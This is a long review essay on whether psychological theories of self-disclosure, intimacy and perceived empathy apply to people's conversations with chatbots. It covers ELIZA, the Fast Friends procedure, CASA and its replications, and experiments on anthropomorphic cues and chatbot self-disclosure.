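# Do theories of human communication apply to conversations with AI? Self-disclosure, intimacy and perceived empathy

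## Theories of how people become close, and what it means for them to transfer

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the first one, ELIZA, between 1964 and 1966, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, and some people who typed to it acted as if it understood them. Psychologists built their theories of how people open up to each other, come to feel understood and grow close on pairs of human beings. People's reactions to ELIZA were an early sign that parts of those theories might also describe a person talking to a machine.

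Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) describes a simple mechanism. The program scanned each typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence according to a template, and inserted one of the pieces into a stock phrase. From "It seems that you hate me", a template could pick out "you" and "me", keep the words between them, and produce "What makes you think I hate you". Keywords were ranked, so "everybody" took precedence over "I" and triggered a question about whom in particular the user had in mind. If a sentence contained no keyword, the program printed a filler such as "Please go on" or brought back an earlier remark that contained the word "my". The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), who write about the recovered source code, argue that ELIZA was a more sophisticated platform than its popular image suggests. Their argument concerns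 its architecture, and the program still discarded almost every sentence after replying to it.

Weizenbaum chose the therapist's role for ELIZA because a psychiatrist can pose as knowing almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. This assumption lets the speaker keep a "sense of being heard and understood". Weizenbaum insisted that people themselves supplied the knowledge and insight they credited to their partner.

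The most famous evidence is an anecdote from Weizenbaum's *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967). His secretary, who had long watched him work on the program and knew it was a machine, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. He took this as evidence that the program gave an illusion of understanding. The anecdote supports only the narrower claim that she considered what she was typing private, at least from Weizenbaum. He does not record whether she felt understood. His other users were also less naive than the legend suggests, because he had told them to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist and to pretend they were talking to one. When they dropped the role, the replies quickly got worse.

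Still, a program that didn't understand what people told it got them to talk about personal matters and convinced some of them that a human was answering. Theories of human closeness can help explain this because they divide the process of becoming close into steps, so we can ask what the listener has to supply at each step.

### From disclosure to closeness

The oldest of these accounts is social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973. It concerns self-disclosure, which means telling another party personal facts, thoughts or feelings. Disclosure has breadth, the range of topics a person talks about, and depth, how private the matter is. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) illustrates depth with lines that a language model wrote for an imaginary product designer. At the shallowest level, the designer mentions looking at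 sketches for a new device. One level down, the designer loves how a prototype feels in the hand. Further down, the designer wants to be creative director but wonders whether the appeal is the spotlight or just control over the details. At the deepest level, the designer admits to a tight chest before work goes out and to feeling "like a fraud waiting to be exposed".

In Altman and Taylor's account, people move from one level to the next by continually weighing rewards against costs. Attention, sympathy and enjoyment count as rewards; embarrassment, effort and rejection count as costs. Partners judge how the exchange has gone so far, guess how a more personal one would go, and then go deeper, stay where they are or pull back. Small disclosures therefore let people test a listener before they risk a larger one. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *How AI Companionship Develops* that people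 grow closer by sharing personal information, and disclose more deeply as they grow closer. Reciprocity, the tendency to answer a disclosure with one of similar depth, keeps the two partners' disclosures roughly equal.

If disclosure and liking feed each other, a simple correlation between them says little. Collins and Miller, in *Self-disclosure and Liking* (1994), pooled the existing studies in a meta-analysis and separated three effects, each of which held up:

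- People who disclose intimate things tend to be more liked than people who disclose less.
- People disclose more to those they already like.
- People come to like others as a result of having disclosed to them.

These effects require different things of a listener. The first works on the designer only if the other party discloses something, and so has, or at least appears to have, something to disclose. The second requires only that the designer find the listener likeable. The third requires the least, because it comes from the designer's own act of telling, so it is the most likely to occur with a listener that understands as little as ELIZA did. But liking is weaker than closeness, and none of the three effects explains what a good listener does.

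Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver published the intimacy process model in 1988. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, summarise it as a sequence in which one person discloses something about themselves, the other responds, and closeness follows if the response leaves the discloser feeling understood, validated and cared for. Psychologists call that feeling perceived responsiveness. Even a deep disclosure does not produce it if the other person responds with indifference. In Reis and Shaver's version, each person's motives, needs and fears also affect how they interpret the other, so a kind reply can fail because the discloser hears pity in it.

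Arthur Aron and his colleagues turned these ideas into a laboratory procedure, now known as Fast Friends. In the first study of *The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness* (1997), they paired students in a large psychology class who did not know each other. Each of the 50 pairs received three sets of 12 slips and spent 15 minutes on each set. One partner read a slip aloud, and both answered the question or did the task on it. The first question was whom they would like as a dinner guest. By the third set, they were telling each other when they had last cried in front of another person. Pairs in the comparison group followed the same routine with small-talk topics, such as their last trip to the zoo or the merits of artificial Christmas trees.

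Afterwards the partners separated and rated how close they felt. On one measure, the Inclusion of Other in the Self scale, they chose which of seven pairs of circles labelled "self" and "other", ranging from barely touching to almost merged, best described their relationship. The researchers averaged this with a second seven-point measure, on which the partners rated their closeness directly. The disclosure pairs scored 4.06 and the small-talk pairs 3.25, a gap of 0.88 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions in psychology.

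Two follow-up studies tested other parts of the procedure. Matching partners on important attitudes made no detectable difference, and neither did telling them to expect to like each other. Making closeness the stated goal had no overall effect either, though it helped introverts catch up with extraverts. The samples were big enough to detect large effects and most medium ones, so small effects remain possible. The closeness seems to have come from the tasks themselves, which combined several elements. Both partners answered every slip, so disclosure was reciprocal, and several slips asked them to say what they liked about each other. The last slip covered the whole intimacy process model, since one partner shared a personal problem, asked for advice, and asked the other to reflect back how he or she seemed to feel about it. The experiment therefore shows that escalating, mutual, affectionate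 disclosure produces more closeness than small talk, but not whether disclosure alone would. Sprecher (2021), in *Closeness and other affiliative outcomes generated from the Fast Friends procedure*, later compared the procedure with both small talk and unstructured self-disclosure, and according to Kwok and colleagues, neither produced the same effect.

After 45 minutes, participants in the three studies rated their closeness to their partner at an average of 3.82 on the circles scale. A separate sample of students at the same university gave the closest relationship in their lives an average of 4.65. On that comparison, the average rating for a new acquaintance was higher than about 30% of students' ratings of their closest relationship. This is hard to take at face value, and Aron and colleagues concede that people may use the scale differently in an experiment. They think the feeling resembles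 the closeness of ordinary relationships, but they doubt that the procedure creates loyalty, dependence or commitment. Seven weeks after the third study, 57% of the 58 pairs they could follow up had talked again and 35% had done something together, but there was no control group to show how many classmates would have done so anyway.

### One disclosure, followed through

Feeling understood and cared for overlaps with receiving empathy, which covers several abilities. One is sharing a feeling, as when a listener becomes anxious on hearing the designer's story. Another is taking a perspective, such as working out why someone good at the job is frightened of sending off a drawing. A third is concern, or wanting the designer to be all right. People can have one without the others, as with a confidence trickster, who is often excellent at taking perspectives but has no concern for the victim.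 Perceived empathy, by contrast, is how empathic a reply seems to its recipient or to an observer, whatever its author feels. Weizenbaum gave an example of a reply that sounds concerned even though the listener doesn't know what is wrong. A foreigner with little English hears "I am very unhappy these days", catches only "I am", and, wanting to appear sympathetic, asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days.

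The first step in the intimacy process model is the decision to speak. If the designer tells a colleague over lunch about the tight chest and the fear of exposure as a fraud, the disclosure makes the designer vulnerable, because the colleague may think less of the designer or repeat the story to their manager. Only a partner with a mind can think less of anyone. If the listener cannot judge, one large disadvantage of disclosure in Altman and Taylor's theory disappears and speaking gets easier, but it also no longer shows much trust. Some risk can remain, because a written record of the confession could reach the employer.

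Next the colleague has to make sense of what the designer said, which assumes that the colleague has both a mind and a history. Weizenbaum argued in 1967 that people understand one another through structures of belief built up over a whole life, and that any two people share some of this simply by being human. Someone who has dreaded a deadline knows roughly what the tight chest is like. But he also wrote that no human being fully understands another, and that in practice people settle for understanding "within acceptable tolerances", which depend on the purpose of the conversation. Shared history is therefore a matter of degree, and a listener could have enough of it to give advice but too little to console.

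The colleague answers: "I was sick before my first client pitch. And your last three designs went into production." Some of this reply's effect comes from its wording, which anything able to produce the same words could match. The rest depends on who is speaking. The reassurance about the designs carries weight because the colleague has seen the work and was free to think it poor. The colleague also answers one disclosure with another, admitting something true and embarrassing, and gives up a lunch hour for the conversation. This part of the model depends on a partner with a past to draw on and something to lose. Smith and colleagues point out that chatbots have no memories, fears or experiences to disclose, and no tangible needs for a user to attend to.

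Then the designer interprets the reply. Strictly, perceived responsiveness requires only that the designer believe the colleague understands and cares. That belief can be false, as Weizenbaum remarked it may be even in ordinary life. This is how people could feel understood by ELIZA. Smith and colleagues accept that the model works this way for feelings of connection, which should arise whenever people disclose and perceive the replies as understanding, validating and caring. That seems right, but the perception could have more than one source. The designer may take comfort in the sentence itself, or in the fact that a busy person chose to say it. Smith and colleagues emphasize the second source, since being chosen by a selective partner is especially rewarding.

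As Aron and colleagues describe Reis and Shaver's view, intimacy is also mutual, a process in which *each* person feels that the other understands, validates and cares for him or her. A week later the colleague asks how the presentation went and then confides a worry about money, so the designer becomes the listener. This part of the process needs a partner who remembers and has troubles of its own, however generously the designer perceives that partner. A one-sided version may well make the designer feel close to the partner, but it is only part of what the theory describes.

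### Four questions of transfer

"Do theories of human closeness transfer to machines?" is too coarse a question, because one can answer yes and no to it on the same evidence. There are at least four questions in it:

1. Do people behave the same way with a machine?
2. Do they do so for the same cause?
3. Do they have the same feeling?
4. Do they get the same benefit?

Weizenbaum's secretary typed things to his program that she wanted to keep private, as she might have told them to a person, but her behaviour doesn't show why. Perhaps the replies triggered habits she had learned with people. The theory known as Computers Are Social Actors offers this kind of explanation, holding that people apply rules of human interaction to machines that show social cues. Or perhaps she spoke freely because no person was listening. Both explanations fit the same transcript, but they make opposite predictions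 about what would happen if the program became more lifelike. She should open up more under the first explanation but might open up less under the second, because a lifelike listener seems more like someone who judges. The cause therefore affects how long a finding stays valid. If people confide in a machine because it forgets, findings about their confiding will not apply to a version with a memory.

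Feelings are harder to measure than behaviour because researchers mostly have to ask people about them. People can rate closeness on the circles scale after talking to a machine as easily as after talking to a person, and equal ratings would be real but inconclusive evidence that they feel equally close to both. Students may already use the scale differently for a stranger in a classroom than for their best friend, so they may well use it differently for a program.

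Even between people, feeling close doesn't establish that a relationship benefits them. Fast Friends produces a feeling of closeness in under an hour, but its inventors think it probably doesn't produce loyalty or commitment. Aron and colleagues distinguish *feeling* close from *behaving* close, which covers time spent together, shared activities and mutual influence. Relationship researchers put great weight on mutual influence, which they call interdependence. Testing whether a conversation improves someone's life in a lasting way requires different measures and much longer follow-up than testing whether it makes them feel close that evening.

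### Source and label

To answer these questions, a study has to separate who or what wrote a comforting reply (the source) from whom the experimenter names as the writer (the label). The two match in everyday life, but an experiment can vary them independently. A reply written by a human or an AI can be labelled as either, which gives four conditions.

| | Label: a person | Label: an AI |
|---|---|---|
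| **Source: a person** | An ordinary human conversation | Human words that readers credit to a machine |
| **Source: an AI** | Machine words that readers credit to a human | A conversation with an open chatbot |

The comparison between the top left and bottom right cells sets a person against a chatbot, with readers told truthfully who wrote each reply. This resembles real life, but it changes both who wrote the replies and who readers think wrote them. If the human replies are rated higher, the machine may have written worse replies, or readers may have marked down good ones on learning where they came from. If the two tie, the machine may have written better replies and lost the whole advantage because they were labelled as AI.

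Comparing within a column holds the label fixed and tests the effect of the words, while comparing within a row holds the words fixed and tests the label effect, which is the drop in ratings when people attribute the same words to an AI instead of a person. In the designer's lunch example, the source affects what the colleague answers, and the label affects how the designer interprets it. If identical words comfort the designer less under an AI label, perceived responsiveness depends partly on beliefs about the partner's mind or motives. Equal comfort under both labels would mean that the words were sufficient.

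The two can also interact, so a study that varies only one of them may mislead. "I was sick before my first client pitch" is a personal disclosure under a human label but plainly untrue under an AI label, so the same sentence may help under one label and hurt under the other. Studies in the top-right cell, where a hidden person types the "chatbot's" replies, can show how people treat something they take for a machine, but not whether a machine could have written those replies.

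Weizenbaum anticipated much of this in 1966. He proposed experiments in which subjects would believe that a person at another typewriter was answering them, and asked how far one could degrade the script before they stopped believing it. He then considered subjects who know from the start that they are communicating with a machine, and asked what the conversation would lead them to believe about it. Some of his subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. An experimenter can label the partner as human or machine, but no label guarantees that participants believe it. The theories are about what participants believe, so a careful study has to ask them.

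## Why people treat machines socially

Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program and still wanted privacy. In the 1990s Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, and several colleagues developed the Computers Are Social Actors theory (CASA) to explain this kind of behaviour, which they expected even from people who know their partner is a machine. If they were right, theories of human closeness are more likely to apply to chatbots, but if the effect wears off or holds only for some machines, each theory has to be tested separately.

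### A cue, a script and no second thought

CASA starts from social scripts, which are mental records of how a familiar kind of encounter usually goes. Someone ordering a beer, for example, already knows who speaks first and when to pay. Nass and Moon (2000) argue in *Machines and Mindlessness* that a computer triggers such a script when it gives a social cue, such as praising the user's work. The user then follows the script without considering whether it suits a machine. They call this mindless, meaning that the user has clear evidence of dealing with a machine but doesn't act on it.

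Reeves and Nass (1996) used evolution to explain why people treat computers socially. For nearly all of human history, only living things behaved socially, and most of them were people, so a fast, automatic response to social behaviour helped our ancestors. Computers are too recent for the brain to have evolved a separate response to them. Reeves and Nass therefore expected everyone, including experts, to respond to computers socially, and did not expect the response to fade with practice.

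They also distinguished it from anthropomorphism, the belief that a thing has human qualities. Someone can be polite to a computer without believing that it has feelings. This limits how much CASA can contribute to theories of closeness. Even if it correctly describes people's manners toward machines, it leaves open whether anyone feels understood or cared for by one.

Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, draw from Nass's writings two conditions for people to treat a machine socially. The machine must give enough social cues, and it must seem to be the source of what it communicates, unlike a telephone, which only carries someone else's words. A stapler with googly eyes, for example, does not meet these conditions. But nobody has specified how many cues are enough. This makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can always blame a null result on weak cues.

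A rival explanation, which Sundar and Nass (2000) considered in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, is that users may be responding socially to an unseen programmer rather than to the machine. Nass's best-known experiment is hard to explain this way because the same people had programmed both computers.

### Rating a computer to its face

Students comment more kindly on a lesson when the teacher who gave it asks them about it than when a stranger does. In *Are people polite to computers?* (1999), Nass, Moon and Carney tested whether people show the same kindness to a computer.

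In the text version, 30 Stanford undergraduates each took a lesson from a desktop computer. It showed them 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and they rated how much they already knew. The experimenters said the computer was choosing facts to suit each student, though everyone saw the same 20. The students then took a 12-question test. The computer told every student that eight answers were right, and praised its own teaching as it reviewed the answers. Finally, the students rated the sessions on adjectives such as "competent", "friendly" and "fair". Ten entered their ratings on the same computer, ten used an identical one in the next room, and ten used paper.

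The designers kept social cues to a minimum, so the program had no face or voice, called itself "this computer" instead of "I", and never mentioned feelings. Even so, students who answered on the computer that had taught them rated it 5.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.5 from those who had moved next door. The gap was about one and a half standard deviations, nearly twice the effect of the Fast Friends procedure. Ratings in the first group also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies, since honest opinions differ more. Students who answered on paper were also less positive than the first group, and a second experiment, with 30 people and a talking computer, produced the same pattern.

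With ten students in each group, an effect this large is probably an overestimate. The experiment also had no human tutor, so it can show that people apply a rule of manners to a computer, but not that they apply it as strongly as they would to a person. Other classic studies that Gambino and colleagues review have the same limitation, because they also compared one computer with another. Participants in those studies rated a computer more favourably when the experimenters called it a teammate, and they preferred computers that flattered them. They also thought a female-voiced machine knew more about relationships and a male-voiced one more about computers.

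*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) reported the first direct replication of the politeness study. It followed the original scripts but left out the paper group. The 132 participants, at Radboud University in the Netherlands, had an average age of about 23. The 74 who rated the tutor on the same computer gave it an average of 5.7, as did the 58 who rated it on another. The first group's answers were also no more uniform. The sample gave an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the test could have missed a politeness effect of up to about 0.3 standard deviations, but not one close to the original size.

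Heyselaar's explanation is novelty. In the early 1990s, even daily users mostly used computers to write documents and e-mail, so a computer that commented on their performance was new. People tend to rate new technology generously at first. Heyselaar explains the mixed results of other studies the same way. Researchers found the effect with a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not with a text chatbot in 2003 or with robots in 2021. This isn't very convincing on its own, because Heyselaar applied the explanation after the results were known, and it is hard to see why a chatbot in 2003 was less novel than a talking navigation system two years later.

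Heyselaar also raises a simpler possibility, that participants may have been polite on both machines because they thought the tutor could see their ratings wherever they typed them. People now often assume that computers share data through the cloud. The averages fit this explanation fairly well, since both groups averaged 5.7, close to the 5.6 given by the polite group in the original study and well above the 4.5 given by franker participants. But Dutch students in 2022 may use the scale differently from Californian students in the 1990s. A group that answered on paper might have helped show which explanation is right.

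### From a familiar machine to a talking one

If the replication is right, the social response is neither universal nor permanent, and the best evidence that minimal cues can produce it no longer stands. This applies less directly to chatbots, because a chatbot calls itself "I", answers what a user has just typed, and often offers sympathy, all of which the politeness experiment deliberately left out. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) makes this argument for large language models, the systems behind current chatbots. It also argues that CASA should hold for them because they are still emerging. That second reason gets weaker every year, and if novelty is what causes the effect, the effect should fade with daily use.

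There are some signs that people treat machines less socially as they get used to them. Lazebnik and colleagues (2025), cited in *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), found that politeness towards AI declines over the course of an interaction, and faster than it does between people. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that people have changed how they phrase requests as they have grown used to chatbots. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026), a near-replication of an earlier experiment, found that a conversational human style still made a chatbot seem more socially present, though the effects were generally smaller than before. Effects often shrink in replications for statistical reasons, so this is weak evidence that novelty is wearing off. The replication also still found an effect, whereas Heyselaar found none.

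Social cues can affect people's attitudes even towards a machine that doesn't talk. In *CASA renovations*, Ratan, Jang and colleagues (2025) found that social cues in a rental app led to more positive attitudes towards the electric scooter itself. However, rental scooters are fairly new, so their novelty could also explain the result.

Changing only whether the partner is labelled a computer or a person gives a more direct test. The strict version of CASA predicts that the label should make little difference, because mindless users ignore such evidence. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003), had 130 students exchange typed messages about surviving a plane crash in the desert, ranking items such as a flashlight and a mirror. Some believed they were talking to a computer program and others to a student next door, but every reply came from the same table of scripted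 lines.

Students who thought they were talking to a person made an average of 11.9 remarks that bore on the relationship, compared with 2.8 for those who thought they were talking to a program. These remarks included compliments, small disclosures and hostile comments. The first group also wrote longer messages, about 35 words versus 28. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) likewise found that people worked harder to impress an interviewer they thought was human.

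The scripted partner in the desert study could argue about a flashlight but could not respond to anything personal that a student told it, so experiments with language models count for more today. The result is still evidence against strict CASA, because the students clearly took the label into account, but it is compatible with a weaker version in which people are social with machines, only less so than with humans. *One size fits all?* (2026) supports a similar conclusion about robots. Its participants treated robots less considerately than humans in a task borrowed from psychology, even after the researchers had adapted it to robots.

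People can carry a habit from human conversation over to machines, or even do it more with machines, for reasons that have nothing to do with closeness. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (2026) describes earlier research in which speakers copied the sentence structure of a computer partner more than that of a human one, apparently because they thought the computer understood less. This is more like speaking slowly to a foreigner than like rapport, though it might pass for rapport in a transcript.

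### Borrowing, adapting or replacing the theories

In a 2020 essay, Westerman, Edwards and colleagues argue that researchers should apply interpersonal theories to AI because CASA research has shown that people respond to technologies much as they do to other people. The proposal relies on CASA more than it needs to. Even if people stopped being mindlessly polite to machines, an apt reply to a confession might still comfort someone for the same reasons a friend's reply would. The better argument for applying these theories is that they make definite predictions, so researchers learn something when a prediction fails.

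Fox and Gambino (2021), in *Relationship Development with Humanoid Social Robots*, examined the main theories one at a time, counting chatbots among the robots, and found that none fitted well. Most of these theories treat a relationship as an exchange:

- Resource theory concerns what partners give each other, such as money, status and love. A robot owns nothing and has no status to confer, and any love goes in one direction.
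- Interdependence and equity theory concern costs and benefits. People who give more than they get become dissatisfied and may leave. A robot bears no costs in this sense and cannot leave, so its user can safely ignore its side of the account.
- Social penetration theory requires two partners with private layers to uncover. The robots of the time covered few topics, had no beliefs or past of their own, and remembered little of earlier conversations.

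Fox and Gambino also warned that first encounters could mislead researchers. Small talk between strangers follows a public script that a machine can imitate, so a single session may look like the start of a human relationship even though the relationship can't develop further.

Part of this case is out of date, because chatbots now talk about almost anything and many keep information from one conversation to the next. But they still have no needs of their own and nothing at stake. Theories should therefore apply to chatbots better where they concern the user's own rewards, fears and sense of being understood than where they concern the balance between two parties.

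Gambino, Fox and Ratan had already suggested why people might depart from human patterns without thinking. In the 1990s people had no scripts for sociable machines, so they borrowed the ones they used with each other. Since then, the share of American households with a computer has risen from under 40% in 1997 to over 80% in 2016, and people now talk to the same assistants again and again. With practice they may have learned human-media scripts, meaning scripts specific to dealing with media, which they apply just as mindlessly. A person who barks "lights off" at a smart speaker is probably acting out of habit, without having considered whether it has feelings.

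The idea accounts for Heyselaar's result and for the extra copying of a computer's sentences. But it could account for almost any result unless researchers describe a script before they look for it, and Gambino and colleagues acknowledge that this descriptive work has barely begun. The classic experiments offer little help with it. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that they typically used one session with a machine that followed fixed rules and kept no record of the user, so they could hardly have shown anyone learning a new script.

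Lombard and Xu's (2021) Media Are Social Actors paradigm, presented in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, instead divides the response into two kinds. Mindless anthropomorphism is an involuntary reaction to strong human cues. In mindful anthropomorphism, people deliberately attribute human qualities to a thing, as drivers do when they name a cherished car. A face, a gaze, a gesture, a human-sounding voice or a humanlike or animal-like shape is a primary cue, and any one of them can create the sense of a social presence. Language, motion and size are secondary cues, which do not reliably do so. Lombard and Xu expect the quality of cues to matter more than their number.

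Treating language as secondary looks odd now that people spend hours talking with text chatbots. Lombard and Xu do accept that responsiveness should be enough by itself to prompt a social response. That may make the theory fit text chatbots, but it leaves unclear whether their users respond mindlessly or mindfully. The theory's prediction is clearer for a chatbot with a human-sounding voice.

Other researchers start from parasocial theory, which concerns the one-sided bonds that people form with media figures such as television presenters. It appeals to them because it already explains strong attachment to someone who cannot return it. Rupprechter, Dienlin and Hartmann (2026), in *AI-RP*, object that researchers use "parasocial" for both a momentary interaction and a lasting relationship, and so conflate the two. They also object that a chatbot always answers its user, whereas a presenter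 cannot answer a viewer. This second objection seems right about the conversation but weaker about the bond, because Rupprechter and colleagues themselves describe users as having an "illusion of mutuality", a phrase from the 1956 paper that founded parasocial theory.

Rupprechter and colleagues propose the AI relationship process framework, which has four steps. A chatbot's characteristics shape how users perceive it, those perceptions guide how they communicate with it, and the communication produces attachment. Users perceive the chatbot through two routes at once. They respond automatically to its cues, as in CASA, and they also know that it is a machine. Rupprechter and colleagues think this is similar to virtual reality, where people can feel that they are balancing on a crane while knowing that they are not. The knowledge takes no effort, and the impression can flip back and forth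 like an optical illusion.

They also want researchers to examine what people type, not only how people say the interaction felt. One of their measures separates "machine talk", such as a bare order to summarise an article, from "social talk", which adds a please, a name and a thank-you. The two routes fit the desert experiment, where the label reduced social behaviour but didn't eliminate it. But a theory with two opposing routes can fit nearly any result until it specifies when each route is stronger.

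Campos-Castillo (2026), in *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction*, looks for causes outside the conversation. In power-dependence theory, people depend more on a partner when they have fewer other sources of what that partner provides. Two users could therefore receive the same replies, know equally well that an AI wrote them, and respond differently because only one has a friend to call. Theories built around cues would not lead a researcher to ask about users' other relationships.

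### What each position predicts when users know

These positions differ most clearly when users know they are talking to an AI. Their authors rarely state a prediction for that case, so several entries below are inferences from their arguments.

| Position | Prediction when users know it is an AI | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict CASA (Nass and Moon) | They respond socially anyway, and the label changes little | A large label effect with identical words |
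| Novelty (Heyselaar) | They respond socially at first, then less as the technology becomes familiar | Long-standing users who respond as socially as new ones |
| Interpersonal theories (Westerman and colleagues) | Disclosure and responsive replies increase closeness, as they do between people | A cause of closeness between people that has no effect, or the opposite one |
| Human-media scripts (Gambino and colleagues) | Experienced users share stable habits that differ from their habits with people | Experienced users with no common pattern, or with the ordinary human one |
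| Media Are Social Actors (Lombard and Xu) | The label matters less when the AI has a human voice or face | A label effect just as large with a voice as with plain text |
| Poor fit (Fox and Gambino) | First conversations look human, but later ones diverge because the AI has no needs or stakes | Relationships that follow the human course for months |
| Parasocial theory | They become attached without needing anything in return | Attachment that forms only when replies answer what the user said |
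| Two routes (Rupprechter and colleagues) | They feel a social presence and know it is a machine, and their behaviour reflects both | Knowledge that either cancels the social response or leaves it untouched |
| Power-dependence theory (Campos-Castillo) | Those with fewer alternatives depend on it more | Equal dependence whatever other support people have |

A single laboratory session cannot separate strict CASA, the novelty account and the poor-fit argument, because all three allow a warm first conversation and differ only in what they predict for later ones. Even if the warmth declined over several weeks, two explanations would remain, since people who are losing interest and people who are learning a brisker way of talking to machines would both say "please" less often. To tell them apart, researchers would have to check whether the users' remaining behaviour settles into a shared pattern.

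## Human-like cues: names, faces and expressed feelings

CASA does not specify which social cues matter or whether some backfire. An anthropomorphic cue is a feature that suggests a person, such as a name, a face, a voice or a statement of feeling. Designers often add such cues because they assume people find a more human-like chatbot easier to talk to. Statements of feeling matter most for theories of closeness because, in those theories, partners reveal something about themselves. But a machine that says it has been frightened is claiming a feeling that most people think no machine can have.

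### Planning and feeling

Psychologists who study mind perception examine which mental capacities people attribute to a person or thing. They divide these capacities into agency (planning, acting and self-control) and experience (feeling things such as pain, hunger or fear). People attribute both to adult humans, but they attribute only some agency and almost no experience to machines.

Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, used this difference to explain the uncanny valley. The roboticist Masahiro Mori had proposed in 1970 that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the robots look almost human and people suddenly find them creepy. Gray and Wegner suspected that a human-like face disturbs people because it suggests that the robot has feelings.

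Researchers showed 120 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a 12-second video of either the face of a robot called Kaspar or the wiring at its back. People who saw the face rated their unease at an average of 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.32 for those who saw the wiring. They also thought the robot more capable of pain and fear, but no more capable of planning. Both averages are close to "not at all", so the face made Kaspar slightly unnerving at most.

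In the second experiment, which showed no face, 45 people read about a supercomputer. Their average unease was 3.27 if they read that it could feel "hunger, fear and other emotions", 1.36 if they read that it could plan ahead and control itself, and 1.22 if they read that it was simply powerful. A third experiment used descriptions of a man. A man who could not feel pain, pleasure or fear unsettled people more than a normal man did (2.88 against 1.88), but a man who could not plan did not. Gray and Wegner concluded that people regard experience as essential to humans and alien to machines, and they suggested that a sophisticated chatbot that conveys emotions might be unnerving too. Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) found a similar order with written descriptions of robots. Robots that could feel were eerier than robots that could plan, which were eerier than robots that were mere tools.

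*Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) summarises a meta-regression by MacDorman (2024), which statistically compared effects across many studies. MacDorman found that how eerie a machine seems often depends more on its appearance than on how much people think it can feel. Describing a machine as able to feel made almost no difference once people could also see it. He still expects mind perception to matter for AI without a body, which includes most chatbots, so his results don't settle Gray and Wegner's prediction about chatbots. An earlier experiment by Stein and Ohler (2017) supports that prediction. People found empathic virtual characters eerier when they believed that an AI controlled the characters than when they believed a person did, although they judged them equally human-like and attractive in both cases.

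People who use companion chatbots seem less troubled. For *Chatbots as Social Companions*, Guingrich and Graziano (2023) surveyed 82 regular users of Replika, a companion app that then ran on an adapted version of GPT-3, and 135 people who did not use it. The survey took place in early 2023. In both groups, people who saw the chatbot as more conscious and human-like also had more positive opinions of it. People who found Replika unnerving had probably stopped using it, which could explain the result for users but not for the others, who only read about the app and imagined using it. Liking a chatbot may also lead people to see more mind in it. However, some experimental evidence does support a positive effect. *From robots to chatbots* (Łukasik and Gut, 2025) describes a bargaining game in which people made more generous offers to an AI that seemed emotional and intentional.

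### A counsellor with feelings of its own

These findings conflict less if a little apparent feeling attracts people and a lot repels them. Gray and Wegner could not have detected this pattern because their computer either had feelings or lacked them. Jang and colleagues therefore varied how much feeling a chatbot counsellor called Cure appeared to have.

The researchers recruited students from Korean universities in November 2025 and analysed ratings from 193 of them. Each student had one short session about academic stress, relationships and time management. The researchers had written all of Cure's messages in advance, and the students answered by clicking ready-made replies. About half saw a photograph of a female counsellor beside the messages, and the rest saw a picture of a faceless robotic device.

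The script came in three versions. Without disclosure, Cure said that high expectations make it hard for many people to move forward. With low disclosure, it said that students it had counselled had this problem and had told it they felt overwhelmed. With high disclosure, it presented the problem as its own: "I have also felt held back by high expectations." In a separate check, 41 adults read all three versions and ascribed more experience to Cure the more it disclosed.

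The students then rated Cure on seven-point scales. Trust meant confidence in its competence as a counsellor, and social presence meant the sense of being with someone. The averages below are adjusted for how much mind each student had ascribed to AI counsellors before the session.

| Rating | Robot picture, no disclosure | Robot picture, low | Robot picture, high | Photograph, no disclosure | Photograph, low | Photograph, high |
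|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy | 3.25 | 4.21 | 3.45 | 2.90 | 3.35 | 4.11 |
| Trust | 4.12 | 4.37 | 3.60 | 3.19 | 3.83 | 4.26 |
| Social presence | 2.76 | 3.45 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 3.20 | 2.82 |
| Authenticity | 3.89 | 4.24 | 3.45 | 2.88 | 3.47 | 3.86 |
| Human-likeness | 3.13 | 4.24 | 3.26 | 2.65 | 3.28 | 3.34 |

With the robot picture, intimacy rose by almost a point from no disclosure to low disclosure, then fell most of the way back at high disclosure. Social presence did the same. Trust and authenticity also peaked at low disclosure, but the differences between levels were too small to be reliable. With the photograph, intimacy, trust and authenticity all rose as disclosure deepened. Social presence rose from no disclosure to low disclosure, then dropped slightly at high disclosure, though that drop could easily be chance.

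The effect of disclosure on intimacy therefore depended on the picture. This interaction accounted for 9% of the variation in intimacy that the other factors left unexplained, which is conventionally a medium-sized effect. The corresponding figures were 7% for trust, 6% for authenticity and 4% for social presence. The social presence effect is smaller than the sample could reliably detect, and the 3% for human-likeness was not statistically significant.

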